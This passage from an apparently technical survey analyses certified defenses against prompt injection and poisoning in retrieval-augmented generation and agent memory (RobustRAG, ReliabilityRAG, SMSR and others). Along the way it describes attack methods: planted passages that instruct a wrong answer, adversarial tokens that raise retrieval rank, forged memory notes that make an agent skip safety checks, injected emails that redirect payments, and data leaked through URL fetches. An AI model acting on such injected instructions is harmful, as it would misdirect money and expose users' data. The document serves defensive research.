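4. The model answers the question again, using only the kept words in alphabetical order and none of the passages.

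The threshold is α times the number of runs that gave an answer, capped at β. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3.

Suppose that seven of the nine remaining honest passages lead to an answer. Six of these answers contain "Lyon", three contain "France", one contains "Porto" and one contains "May". With the attacker's answer there are eight, so the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and a word must appear in at least two answers. Each word then falls into one of three groups:

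- The defender always keeps "Lyon" and "France", because the attacker cannot lower their counts.
- The defender never keeps a word that no honest answer contains, such as "Graz". The attacker can raise its count only to one.
- The attacker decides whether the defender keeps "Porto" and "May". Each needs one more answer to reach the threshold.

The attacker can therefore produce four keyword lists, which contain the two certain words plus "Porto", "May", both or neither. To certify the question, the defender runs the model on all four lists and checks that every answer is correct. A group of 15 words under the attacker's control would produce 32,768 lists, and the defender abandons certification if the group has more than 15 words.

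This limits an injected instruction as much as it limits a false statement. The instruction can take over the run whose input contains it, but the final run receives only words that also appear in at least one answer from an uncorrupted run. The certificate covers the text of the final answer, but not any actions a hijacked run might take if it had access to tools.

The guarantee holds only if the threshold is higher than k'. Two malicious passages could each supply "Graz" and get it past a threshold of 1.6. The defender can raise the threshold to prevent this, but a higher threshold also discards more words from benign passages.

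The threshold can be too low to stop even a single malicious passage. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1 or less when at most four honest passages lead to an answer, and the defender then keeps every word of the attacker's answer. The certification procedure, as printed in the paper, considers only words from honest answers, so it misses this case and could certify a question that is not safe. The effect on the published results may be small, because Xiang and colleagues report the same certified accuracy with α at 0.3, where the problem arises only if at most two honest passages lead to an answer.

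### Combining predictions token by token

A list of keywords loses much of the content of a longer answer, such as a short biography, so RobustRAG's second method combines the runs while the model is still writing. For each new token, the model takes each passage separately, together with the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible token. The defender adds up each token's probabilities across the runs. If the token with the highest total leads the second by more than a threshold η, it becomes the next token. Otherwise, the defender uses the token that the model predicts without any passage.

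A probability is between 0 and 1, so k' malicious passages can change the gap between two totals by at most k'. Let g be the gap between the top two tokens' totals over the remaining honest passages. The table shows what can happen with one malicious passage.

| Threshold η | Top token is certain | Top token or no-passage token | No-passage token is certain | Attacker may choose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
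| 0 | g > 1 | never | never | g ≤ 1 |
| 1 | g > 2 | g ≤ 2 | never | never |
| 4 | g > 5 | 3 < g ≤ 5 | g ≤ 3 | never |

Certification fails if the attacker can choose a token freely. If two tokens are possible, the certification procedure follows both, so the possible answers form a tree. The certified score is the lowest score among the complete answers in that tree. Some biographies had more than a thousand possible versions. In a few experiments, Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of 100 versions, so those results are estimates rather than proofs.

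A higher η protects more answers but makes the model rely more on what it learned in training, which helps little with recent events. Without any passages, Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 30% of general-knowledge questions correctly but only 8% of questions about the news.

### What RobustRAG could certify

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of three sets. Two were versions of RealtimeQA, which consists of questions about recent news, one with multiple-choice options and the other with short free-text answers. The third was Natural Questions, which consists of general questions that people typed into Google. For each question, the researchers retrieved ten passages with Google Search and assumed that the attacker could inject one.

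In the table, the first number in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is certified accuracy.

| Questions | Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 78% / 69% | 81% / 71% | 76.4% / 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 64% / 34% | 71% / 38% | 56.4% / 37.8% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Token by token | 61% / 31% | 62% / 37% | not tested |
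| Natural Questions | Keywords | 56% / 31% | 61% / 26% | 54.2% / 37.0% |
| Natural Questions | Token by token | 53% / 36% | 62% / 29% | not tested |

The vote could certify almost nine tenths of its correct answers on multiple-choice questions, but only between about two fifths and two thirds on short-answer questions. In multiple choice, honest passages that support the same option count as identical votes. When answers are free text, the attacker can exploit differences in wording, and an answer is certified only if the model answers correctly for every keyword list the attacker could produce.

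The defense reduced clean accuracy less than most image defenses do. Defended versions of Llama 2 scored within four points of the undefended model, which scored 79% on multiple choice, 61% on RealtimeQA short answers and 57% on Natural Questions. The largest loss for the two open models was seven points, for Mistral with the token-by-token method on RealtimeQA. Xiang and colleagues eliminated that loss by having each run read three passages instead of one. This lowered certified accuracy, because ten passages then make only four groups and one malicious passage corrupts a quarter of the predictions.

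These were small or early models, all released in 2023. A current model would probably misread fewer passages, so the percentages are weak evidence of what RobustRAG could certify today. The scoring was also lenient. It counted any answer that contained the reference answer as correct, so "Lyon or Porto" would pass.

Certified accuracy fell when the attacker could alter an existing passage instead of injecting one. For Mistral, it dropped from 71% to 59% on multiple choice, from 38% to 28% with keywords on RealtimeQA, and from 29% to 13% with the token-by-token method on Natural Questions.

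Certified accuracy also fell with more malicious passages. On multiple choice, Mistral's was still above 50% with three malicious passages out of ten, but it was zero with five. The voting rule makes that zero unavoidable, because the winner would need a lead of more than five votes and only five honest passages remain.

In actual attacks, the certified versions did much better than the certificates guaranteed. Xiang and colleagues planted a passage that repeated ten times an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Undefended Llama 2 gave that answer to 97% of the RealtimeQA questions. With keyword voting, it did so for 12% and answered 64% correctly, compared with a certified minimum of 34%. A better attack might lower accuracy further, but not below 34% as long as the certificates are valid.

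For biographies, another language model graded each text from 0 to 100 against a reference based on the person's Wikipedia page. Mistral scored 78.4 without a defense and 64.8 with keyword voting, which had a certified score of 46.6. The certificate limits how far an attacker can lower the grade but doesn't guarantee that each sentence is true. An attacker might still be able to change a date of birth without lowering the grade below the certified score.

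RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the undefended system. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each run reads only one passage. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a five- to sevenfold slowdown on their own hardware. Certification takes much longer and, like PatchCleanser's check, works only on unattacked test questions with known answers.

### What separate reading cannot answer

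Xiang and colleagues accept that a certificate is possible only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Honest but irrelevant passages don't count, so if three of ten passages contain the answer and the others are off topic, three malicious passages are enough to prevent a certificate. If only one page on the web gives a small shop's opening hours, one malicious passage is enough. As with the email that gave two days for the same meeting, no rule based on the text alone could do better. The certificate also takes k' as given, and whether anyone can know it in advance is a separate problem.

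The other accepted limit concerns questions that require information from several documents. Suppose a user asks which of two bridges opened first, and each passage gives the date of only one bridge. Every separate run has to abstain, even though the ten passages together contain the answer.

Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. With Mistral 7B and no attack, it answered 57% correctly, compared with 73% for the undefended system. On Natural Questions, the figures were 64% and 71%. Attacks also succeeded more often on HotpotQA. When a planted passage supported a false answer, the defended model gave that answer to 30% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 11% of Natural Questions.

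Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. For the two bridges, the system could look up each date separately and compare them. The final answer would be certified only if both dates were, so the share of certified answers would probably be lower than for simple questions. Some questions are also hard to split in advance because the second search depends on the result of the first.

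Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that even simple questions rarely meet the requirements. Each useful passage must be enough to answer the question on its own, the retriever must find enough of these passages, and the operator must pay for a separate run on each. The first two requirements seem reasonable for a widely reported fact, but they are much harder to meet for a company's internal documents, where a fact may appear in only one file.

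### Removing contradictory passages

A defender can avoid these problems by using the separate answers only to identify suspicious passages, then letting the model read the rest together. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the language model answers the question from each passage alone, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The defender selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie. The language model then reads the full text of the selected passages in a single run.

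If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are malicious, this procedure selects exactly the honest ones. The honest passages make up more than half of the list and don't contradict each other. A malicious passage contradicts every honest one, so any set without contradictions that includes it contains only malicious passages and is smaller than the honest set.

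Real checkers make mistakes. The main theorem in ReliabilityRAG allows the checker to sometimes find a contradiction between two honest answers or miss one between an honest and a malicious answer. If both error rates are low enough and at most one fifth of the passages are malicious, the chance of selecting a malicious passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. The theorem applies only when there are enough passages, and it does not give a specific probability for ten.

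With two malicious passages out of ten, the conditions can be met, for example, by a checker that reports false contradictions just under 5% of the time and misses about 17% of real ones. Shen and colleagues' checker has an error rate of about 9% on an ordinary benchmark and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These results don't show that the checker meets the conditions, though the figures are not directly comparable because the benchmarks also count other kinds of errors.

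A checker also probably has no fixed error rate when an attacker writes some of the text. Honest answers to the same question resemble each other, so wording that hides a contradiction with one of them from the checker will probably hide contradictions with the others too.

An attacker could also write a passage that leads to the honest answer when the model reads it alone but contains an instruction that takes effect only when other passages are present. The defender would select this passage, and the instruction could then control the final run. Shen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a malicious passage leads to a contradictory answer when read alone. RobustRAG doesn't need this assumption, because its proof assumes that the attacker controls the output of every run that includes a malicious passage.

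ReliabilityRAG preserves much more of the information in the passages than RobustRAG. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80.1, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 for the undefended system. When Shen and colleagues planted an instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten passages, ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0, RobustRAG 61.4 and the undefended system 9.8. These results are for particular attacks and do not guarantee similar performance against others.

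### Can the defender trust the ranking?

Finding the largest consistent set takes too long for lists much longer than 20 passages. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples of passages, have the model answer from each sample, and look for contradictions between the answers. In their experiments, they drew 20 samples of two passages each from a list of 50. Each passage was 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it.

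These weights explain much of the method's resistance to attacks on low-ranked passages. A malicious passage at rank 50 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 samples, so the model rarely reads it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 77% both without an attack and with a malicious passage at rank 50, but it fell to 69% when the malicious passage was at rank 1. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 72% to 54%.

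Shen and colleagues also report that accuracy remained decent when the attacker controlled up to 40% of the passages, but these were the lowest-ranked passages. With the weights described above, the bottom 20 of 50 passages together account for less than 4% of the draws.

The ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG papers share three authors but make different assumptions about whether a defender can rely on rank. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine developers have spent more than two decades countering manipulation, so an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the list. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate rank, so malicious passages may appear anywhere in the list. Shen and colleagues' assumption is plausible for a large public search engine but weaker for a company's internal search or a mailbox, where nobody has spent decades fighting manipulation and a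 message can rank first by repeating the words of an expected question.

### Removing passages that look different to an encoder

RAGSentinel, the defense that Quan and colleagues propose, selects passages without asking the language model for separate answers. It uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. The encoder processes the question alone and then the question with each passage. The difference between the two vectors shows how the passage changes the encoder's internal state. The defender subtracts the average difference from each difference, looks for the direction in which most of the results point, and discards passages that deviate too much from it. The language model then reads the remaining passages, at most half of those retrieved, in a single run.

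Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages are all honest if malicious passages are in the minority, the vectors of the honest passages are close together, and the vectors of the malicious passages are far from all the honest ones. The proof does not cover the language model that writes the answer.

The second and third conditions are very strict. The defender subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one, so the vectors for ten passages add up to zero. If one passage is malicious, the average of the nine honest vectors is therefore one ninth as long as the malicious vector and points the opposite way. The theorem requires this average to be more than 1.25 times as long as the greatest distance between any two honest vectors, so the malicious vector must be more than 11 times as long as that distance. Honest passages on the same topic usually differ in content and style,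 so few real lists seem likely to meet this condition.

The filter can work even when the theorem does not apply. In experiments with one malicious passage out of ten, attacks succeeded on at most 11% of questions, and on 3% to 6% of those from Natural Questions. Quan and colleagues found that successful attacks closely corresponded to malicious passages that the filter missed, so the separation assumed in the proof does not always exist. With four or more malicious passages, attacks succeeded more often than the model answered correctly.

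The attacker in this threat model has no access to the encoder and is therefore much weaker than the one RobustRAG allows. The encoder used in most of the experiments, BGE-M3, is publicly available. Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the defense worked but could not query the encoder, and left attackers with direct access as an open problem.

### Proofs about rankings and embeddings

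Some defenses try to keep malicious documents from reaching the language model. Most modern retrievers convert each document and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the text is about. They then return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. An attacker can add words to a document to make its embedding more similar to that of an expected question.

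RAGPart, one of two defenses proposed by Pathmanathan and colleagues, splits each document into fragments and embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, runs a search with each combination, and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. Five fragments give ten combinations of three. If the attacker has planted words in two fragments, only three of the ten combinations contain both, which is fewer than half, so the planted words cannot determine which documents are returned.

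This calculation assumes that a combination with only one planted fragment is harmless, because averaging dilutes the fragment's effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues support this assumption with arguments and experiments but don't prove it. If one planted fragment were enough, the attacker would control nine of the ten combinations.

Their other defense, RAGMask, hides short segments of each document in turn. If hiding a segment makes the document much less similar to the question, the defender removes that segment and ranks the documents again. The method resembles masking an image, but the theoretical analysis covers only RAGPart. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) also reranks documents to push down malicious ones, but claims no formal guarantee.

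Neither RAGPart nor RAGMask can stop a document that is both relevant and false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. Its embedding should be similar to that of a question about France's capital, as a true answer's would be. A proof about how documents are ranked therefore cannot replace a proof about the answer.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove a result about the embedding that the language model receives. They form every group of three passages from a list of eight and represent each group by its passages' embeddings. They look for the group at the center of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings instead of the passages' text.

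The proof requires most groups to contain no malicious passage. Eight passages form 56 possible groups of three. One malicious passage leaves 35 clean groups, which is enough, but two leave only 20, so the condition fails even though six of the eight passages are clean.

The theorem limits the angle by which an attack can turn the selected embedding. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, which means they are unrelated by the usual measure. The average limits that Tan and colleagues report under attack range from 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the language model, the questions and the attack, so many of these limits rule out very little.

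PRA-RAG performed well against the attacks tested. With the small model Vicuna 7B on MS MARCO, a set of questions from web searches, it answered 68% of the questions correctly under attack, and the attack succeeded on 1%. RobustRAG's figures were 40% and 7%. PRA-RAG was also faster, taking about 6 seconds per question compared with 27. But Tan and colleagues designed it mainly to resist false information, not planted instructions. Their theorem also doesn't limit how much the answer can change when the embedding turns by a given angle, so even a small turn might change "Lyon" to "Porto".

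## Can the number of corrupted documents or memories be bounded?

A large sticker is hard to place in front of a camera and easy to notice, which gives a defender some reason to assume a maximum patch size, even if the assumed size is sometimes wrong. Text has hardly any such limits, because an attacker can easily copy and reword a passage and write it so that it ranks high in a search. RobustRAG and most related defenses simply assume that few of the retrieved passages are malicious. An operator who controls write access to a collection, such as an agent's memory, can try to enforce a limit on malicious entries, but the remaining entries may still be false.

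### How many planted passages reach the model?

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 623 search queries on two small collections of scientific and medical texts. For each query, they planted five documents that contained the query itself. The five made up 0.10% or 0.14% of the collection, but on average between 3.6 and 5.0 of them reached the top ten results, depending on the collection and the search method. RobustRAG uses only the top ten, and its vote cannot certify any answer when five of them are malicious.

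An attacker rarely knows exactly how a user will word a question, but matching part of the wording can be enough to get a planted document retrieved. On 162 longer queries, Sung and colleagues planted five documents that each contained only two words from the query, chosen at random. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

These collections had only a few thousand documents each, but larger ones may not be safer. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted a single text in each of 11 collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. A text containing only a malicious instruction never reached the top five search results. When they added about ten tokens, chosen by an automated search to make the text resemble an expected question, it reached the top five almost every time in most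 of the collections. Collection size made no visible difference.

The automated search cost as little as $0.21 per question, so an attacker could try to fill all ten places for about two dollars. But the search requires access to the system's embedding model or a similar one. When the system used an OpenAI model, tokens chosen for one small open model got the text into the top five only 10% of the time.

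Planted entries can also be overrepresented in what an agent retrieves from its memory, the store of notes it keeps from earlier sessions. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) put ten entries that recommended unsafe shortcuts into a store with 100 honest ones. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 entries the agent retrieved were planted. The test was small and used handwritten entries, but it shows that 9% of a store can supply almost half of what an agent retrieves.

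Other researchers think attacks will be harder in practice. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that many attacks become much weaker when the system splits documents into short passages and reranks them, as real systems often do. It also proposes an attack designed for such systems. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) considers it impractical to corrupt a majority of the top results, because planting and maintaining so many passages would cost too much. That is most plausible for popular topics, since Chang and colleagues found that their attack failed mainly when the collection already had documents that closely matched the question.

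### Can a filter keep the number low?

A defender could try to enforce a limit by removing documents that look planted. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing too many of the query's words. The strictest version they discuss in detail rejects any document with at least 40% of these words, weighted by rarity. When the planted documents contained four words from the query, this filter reduced the share of queries with a planted document in the top ten to 5.3% in one collection and 0.3% in the other. But it also removed so many legitimate documents that, even without an attack, a standard score for ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.082 in the first collection and from 0.267 to 0.065 in the second. With a threshold of 95%, the ranking was better, but planted documents still reached the top ten for 78.0% and 22.3% of queries.

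A defender could also look for near-identical passages, but an attacker can avoid repetition. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack that varies the passages supporting a false answer and adds others that reframe the evidence for the true answer. The experiment limits the attack to a fixed number of passages per question, but nothing in an open collection would enforce that limit.

Voting during retrieval doesn't solve the problem either. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that the usual guarantee for a majority vote covers a single decision, such as which document comes first. A system that returns several documents can still return a malicious one further down the list. If it returns only the first, it may miss information it needs.

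### A certificate for agent memory

An operator has more control over an agent's memory than over the web. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, uses this control to certify answers drawn from memory. The name stands for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, and the method works as follows:

1. When the agent stores an entry, a trusted server signs it. The signature is a code computed from the text, the session and the time with a secret key.
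2. When a user asks a question, the system ignores entries without a valid signature and retrieves the m most relevant of the others.
3. The system draws k of these m entries at random, and the language model answers from them. It repeats this several times, drawing a new sample each time.
4. A second language model, the judge, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system returns the first answer that has the most common label.

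The signatures stop an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key. In Sharma's tests, such attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time without a defense and never succeeded with signatures. A legitimate user can still get the agent to store and sign a false entry, so the random samples have to limit the damage.

Suppose that m is 20, k is 5, and one of the 20 candidates is bad. A sample leaves out 15 of the 20 candidates, so it misses the bad one with probability 15/20, or 75%. Sharma assumes the worst, that every sample with a bad entry leads to a malicious answer. Each run is then malicious with probability 25%. With five runs, the probability that at least three are malicious is

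10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five malicious runs. The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which runs are malicious. The terms add up to Sharma's bound of 10.4%. The bound does not depend on how relevant the bad entry appears, because the system is equally likely to draw any of the 20 candidates.

If t of the m candidates are bad, a random sample of k candidates misses all of them with probability C(m − t, k)/C(m, k), the same formula as for random samples of tokens. The table shows the resulting bounds and the attack success rates that Sharma measured, each over 450 trials. The smaller sets of candidates come from a store with only ten honest entries.

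| Bad entries | Candidates | Samples with a bad entry | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 44.7% | 40.2% | not tested |
| 3 | 20 | 60.1% | 68.4% | not tested |
| 1 | 11 | 45.5% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 68.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 80.4% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. To keep the bound at about 10%, the system needs roughly 19 candidates for every bad entry, so three bad entries require 57 candidates. The bound also applies to each question separately, because the system draws new samples every time. If ten employees ask the same question, the chance that at least one gets the malicious answer could be as high as 66%.

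The measured rates in the table are all below their bounds. Sharma also tested planted entries that repeated the false claim in different words. In the small store, one, two and three of these entries succeeded 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2% of the time. All three rates are slightly above their bounds. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but errors in the proof's assumptions could also explain it.

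### Why uniform answers can win a vote

The judge is there because an attacker can easily exploit a simple count of identical answers. Suppose an attacker plants a false expense limit, and two of five runs answer "The limit is $50,000". The other three samples contain no information about the limit, so those runs produce three differently worded versions of "I don't know". The false answer wins with two votes to one for each of the others, although most of the runs rejected it or never saw it.

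Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect and notes that researchers already knew the general problem from other work on voting over model answers. In one pass through 15 test scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of them when the vote counted identical strings. Counting the judge's labels for the same answers reduced this to 13.3%, because all the "don't know" answers were labeled "neither" and counted together. The 13.3% was a lucky result from a small test; over 30 repetitions, the rate with labels was the 37.8% in the table. Sharma did not repeat the string count.

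### Does the proof match the algorithm?

The proof assumes that the malicious label needs at least three of the five runs to win, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. If two answers are labeled "malicious", two "correct" and one "neither", there is a tie, and the algorithm has no stated rule for breaking it. If ties can go to the malicious answer, the attacker needs only two bad samples out of five. With one bad entry among 20 candidates, the probability of at least two bad samples is 36.7%, compared with 10.4% for at least three.

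A rule that never breaks a tie in favor of the malicious label would restore the bound for five runs, but not for the seven runs that Sharma suggests to lower the bound to 7.1%. With seven runs, three "malicious" labels would beat two "correct" and two "neither" labels without a tie, and the chance of at least three bad samples is 24.4%. The proof would be valid for any number of runs if the system answered only when one label had more than half of the votes.

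The proof also assumes that a sample without a bad entry never leads to an answer labeled "malicious". But the model might produce the attacker's answer on its own, or the judge might mislabel a harmless answer. If 5% of runs on clean samples received that label, the bound for one bad entry among 20 would rise from 10.4% to 14.7%.

A more serious problem is that the judge receives only the question and an answer, which are not enough to determine whether a company's expense limit is $5,000 or $50,000. If the judge could identify the right answer, the vote would be unnecessary, because the system could return any answer labeled "correct". As written, the algorithm even returns an answer that the judge has labeled "malicious" if that label is the most common.

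Sharma checked the judge by having a second model relabel 84 answers, and the two agreed on 97.6% of them. This shows the labels are consistent, but two models can make the same mistake. An attacker could also try to write an entry that leads to a false answer the judge labels "correct". If the honest runs get the same label, the system returns the first answer of the five, which comes from a bad sample 25% of the time. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might fool the judge, but the 10.4% bound doesn't account for this.

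A defense could avoid judging truth by grouping answers by meaning and returning a group's answer only if more than half of the runs fall in that group. This would keep the bound if the grouping is reliable and clean samples never lead to the false answer.

Even then, the guarantee would only be that the attacker's answer rarely wins, and the right answer could still lose. If a single honest entry among the 20 contains the expense limit, it appears in a sample as often as a single bad entry does, so unless the model can guess the limit, the true answer also gets a majority at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma reports that the full defense answered 85% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 90% for the undefended system, but apparently measured this in the store with ten honest entries. In the larger store, the right answer can win reliably only if several entries support it.

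### Can a filter certify memory without signatures?

Sharma argues that a certificate requires signatures or some other record of provenance (where an entry came from). The supporting theorem covers filters whose decision is determined by the question and the text of a single entry. It assumes that, for any question, an attacker can write a fluent text that the search system rates as relevant. In the proof, the attacker adds a false claim to a long, relevant text, and Sharma concludes that every such filter will admit it.

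The conclusion is too broad. A filter that admits nothing, or admits only texts on a fixed list of approved policies, fits the theorem's description and never lets a malicious entry through. The proof works for filters that only check whether an entry is relevant enough, but it does not show that every filter must accept the attacker's text.

A narrower claim does hold, which is that a filter that sees only the text and the question cannot admit every true statement and also block every false one. Suppose that one company's expense limit is $5,000, another's is $50,000, and both use the same filter. If the filter admits the true limit at each company, it must admit both limits at both companies, so an attacker at the first company can plant the $50,000 limit.

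The theorem also doesn't cover methods that compare several entries or choose them at random. RAGSentinel, the filter that Quan and colleagues certified under strict conditions, needs no signatures. Sharma notes that the theorem does not apply to SMSR's own random samples. The bound for those samples doesn't use the signatures and requires only a limit on the number of bad entries among the candidates.

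*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) certifies a filter that uses only content, against a restricted set of attacks. A planted entry has to resemble a user's question to be retrieved, so the filter rejects new entries that resemble past questions much more closely than ordinary memories do. The certificate covers entries that are closer to the target question, by at least a certain margin, than any honest memory in a reference set. An attacker can avoid meeting that condition by writing an entry that is only about as relevant as an honest one. Gowda also found that replacing words with synonyms let planted entries evade the filter while the agent still retrieved them almost as often.

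Signatures still help the operator enforce a limit on bad entries. Outsiders cannot add entries without the key, and each signature covers a session number, which can help the operator trace entries to users. Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user may write, rejecting near-duplicates, and keeping logs so the operator can remove planted entries later.

None of these measures guarantees a small number of corrupted entries for a particular question. Entries stay in memory, so a user limited to one per day can still add 20 in 20 days, or sooner with several accounts. An attacker can evade the duplicate check by rewording entries, and the check may also remove honest entries that repeat a true answer and would have helped it win the vote. A limit per user limits the whole attack only if the operator also knows how many accounts the attacker controls and how long entries remain in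 the store.

### What does a signature prove?

A valid signature proves that the trusted server signed this exact entry, but not that the entry is true or even that its ideas came from the agent. Sharma showed this with an attacker who only talked to the agent. The agent wrote the false claims into memory, the server signed them, and they were among the candidates in all 150 trials. The attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defense and 5.3% with SMSR, but the signatures did not contribute to this improvement because every planted entry had a valid one.

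*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested signatures alone against a compromised plugin that had permission to write to memory. The plugin added notes claiming that the agent had already carried out a required safety check, such as validating the source of a medical record. When the notes were reworded and the system accepted only signed entries, GPT-4o skipped the check in 99% of trials, about the same as with no defense. The smaller model Llama-3.1-8B skipped it in 44%, the same as without signatures. The test did not cover SMSR's random samples.

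A more precise record of origin can help when an agent summarizes untrusted text. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that trust scores based on content are easy to manipulate, because a planted entry can earn a high score by sounding confident. It proposes capping an entry's score at that of its original source, even if a trusted part of the system has passed it on. This can stop an outsider's claim from gaining trust when the agent copies it into its own notes, but a trusted source can still be wrong.

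Rahman and Kim check claims about the agent's own actions against a separate log. The software that carries out the actions keeps this log, and plugins cannot write to it. If the agent tries to skip a safety check because its memory records the check as done, the system looks for a matching event in the log and makes the agent do the check if there is none. None of the 300 attacks with reworded notes succeeded against any of the three models tested, and the method did not block any legitimate skips. It protects only the decisions that developers connect to the log, and it cannot check facts about the outside world, such as whether the expense limit is $5,000 or $50,000.

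## Why is an agent's action harder to certify than a label or an answer?

The certificates for images and retrieval protect a single output computed from a fixed input. An agent takes a series of actions, and each one can change what it reads next. Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay a printing firm's invoice. The firm's account number appears in only one email, which an attacker may have altered. Masking and voting cannot certify this payment because the task breaks the assumptions their proofs rely on. A rule that lets the agent act only when enough separate sources agree gives a valid guarantee, but it blocks the payment.

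### One email, one account number

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection against agents, contains almost the same task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. According to *PEAR* (2025), which reproduces the test, the agent passes if it sends exactly 98.70 to a specific account. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies this request as leaving a parameter open, because the user doesn't give the account number and the agent has to take it from the bill. Anyone who can edit the bill can therefore redirect the money while the agent still appears to do what the user asked.

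Image and retrieval certificates need redundant evidence. A panda is usually still recognizable with two regions of the photograph hidden, and several news articles may name the same city. But the account number appears only once in the email, so some mask hides it completely, and double masking cannot certify the action even when the email is untouched. RobustRAG cannot certify it either, because the right account gets only one vote and would need a lead of more than one to withstand one malicious passage.

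Other details of the payment may have more support. The firm's name could appear in dozens of old emails, and a purchase order may list the price. But if the account is wrong, the payment still goes to the attacker, even when the name and amount are correct.

### Comparing and running the proposals

Voting also requires outputs the defender can compare. A payment is easier to compare than a free-text answer because it consists of a few fields. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) compare amounts as numbers and account numbers by their letters and digits alone, so differences in formatting don't split the vote.

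Voting on each field separately can still produce a payment that no run proposed. Suppose one run proposes paying a printer $1,200 into account A, another proposes paying the printer $900 into account B, and a third proposes paying a caterer $1,200 into account B. The majority values are the printer, $1,200 and account B. Pandey and colleagues prevent this by tying each piece of evidence to one transaction before counting votes.

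Whole runs are harder to compare than single payments. An agent may search the mailbox first in one run and open a list of suppliers first in another, and both runs may end with the correct payment. A defender who compares only the final payments ignores the agent's other actions.

Running an agent on several masked copies of an input can have side effects. PatchCleanser can classify 36 masked copies of a photograph without affecting anything outside the computer. An assistant that worked through 20 masked copies of the email with its payment tool switched on could pay the invoice 20 times. If the payment is the last step, the defender can instead collect the proposed payments, compare them, and execute the winner once. But if the bank first has to register a new payee and return a reference number, the runs cannot continue without contacting the bank.

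An agent can cause harm even when it only reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that summarizes an email and can also fetch web pages. An injected instruction gets it to fetch an address that contains the user's private account number. The attacker, who runs the website, receives the number as soon as the request arrives, and keeps it even if a later vote rejects everything this run proposed.

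### How one step changes the next

The image proofs assume that the attacker changes one region and everything else stays the same. This assumption fails for an agent because its actions affect what it reads next. Let o₁ be the first text the agent reads, and let a₁ be the action it then takes. The tool's reply to a₁ is the next text, o₂, which influences the next action, a₂, and so on. If the attacker changes o₁ and the agent takes a different action as a result, o₂ changes too, even if the attacker never touched its source.

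In an honest run, the assistant searches the mailbox for the invoice, reads the email and sends the payment. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the email saying that the firm's new bank details are on a certain web page. The assistant opens the page instead of paying. It then follows the instructions on that page, which the attacker wrote, to search the mailbox for bank statements and open another page. An injected sentence of perhaps 15 tokens has led the assistant to read statements it would never have opened in the honest run, along with thousands of tokens of the attacker's text.

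Masking that sentence would prevent all of this if the attacker has planted nothing else. But suppose the agent reads ten documents, each with one injected span, and the defender has 20 masks for each document. There are then 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations of masks, and only some of them are certain to hide every span. The agent would also need a separate run for each combination, because different masks can lead it to read different documents.

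The attacker may be able to choose the text after seeing the agent's call. For example, an attacker who controls a search engine can read the agent's query before deciding what to return. For this reason, Dongol's proofs exclude tools whose reply depends on the call.

Some requests also legitimately allow untrusted text to influence what the agent does. Another AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions precisely. *AutoDojo* labels this request action-open. The defender cannot specify the right action without reading the notices, so a certificate would have to distinguish the landlord's instructions from an attacker's.

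### From one step to a whole run

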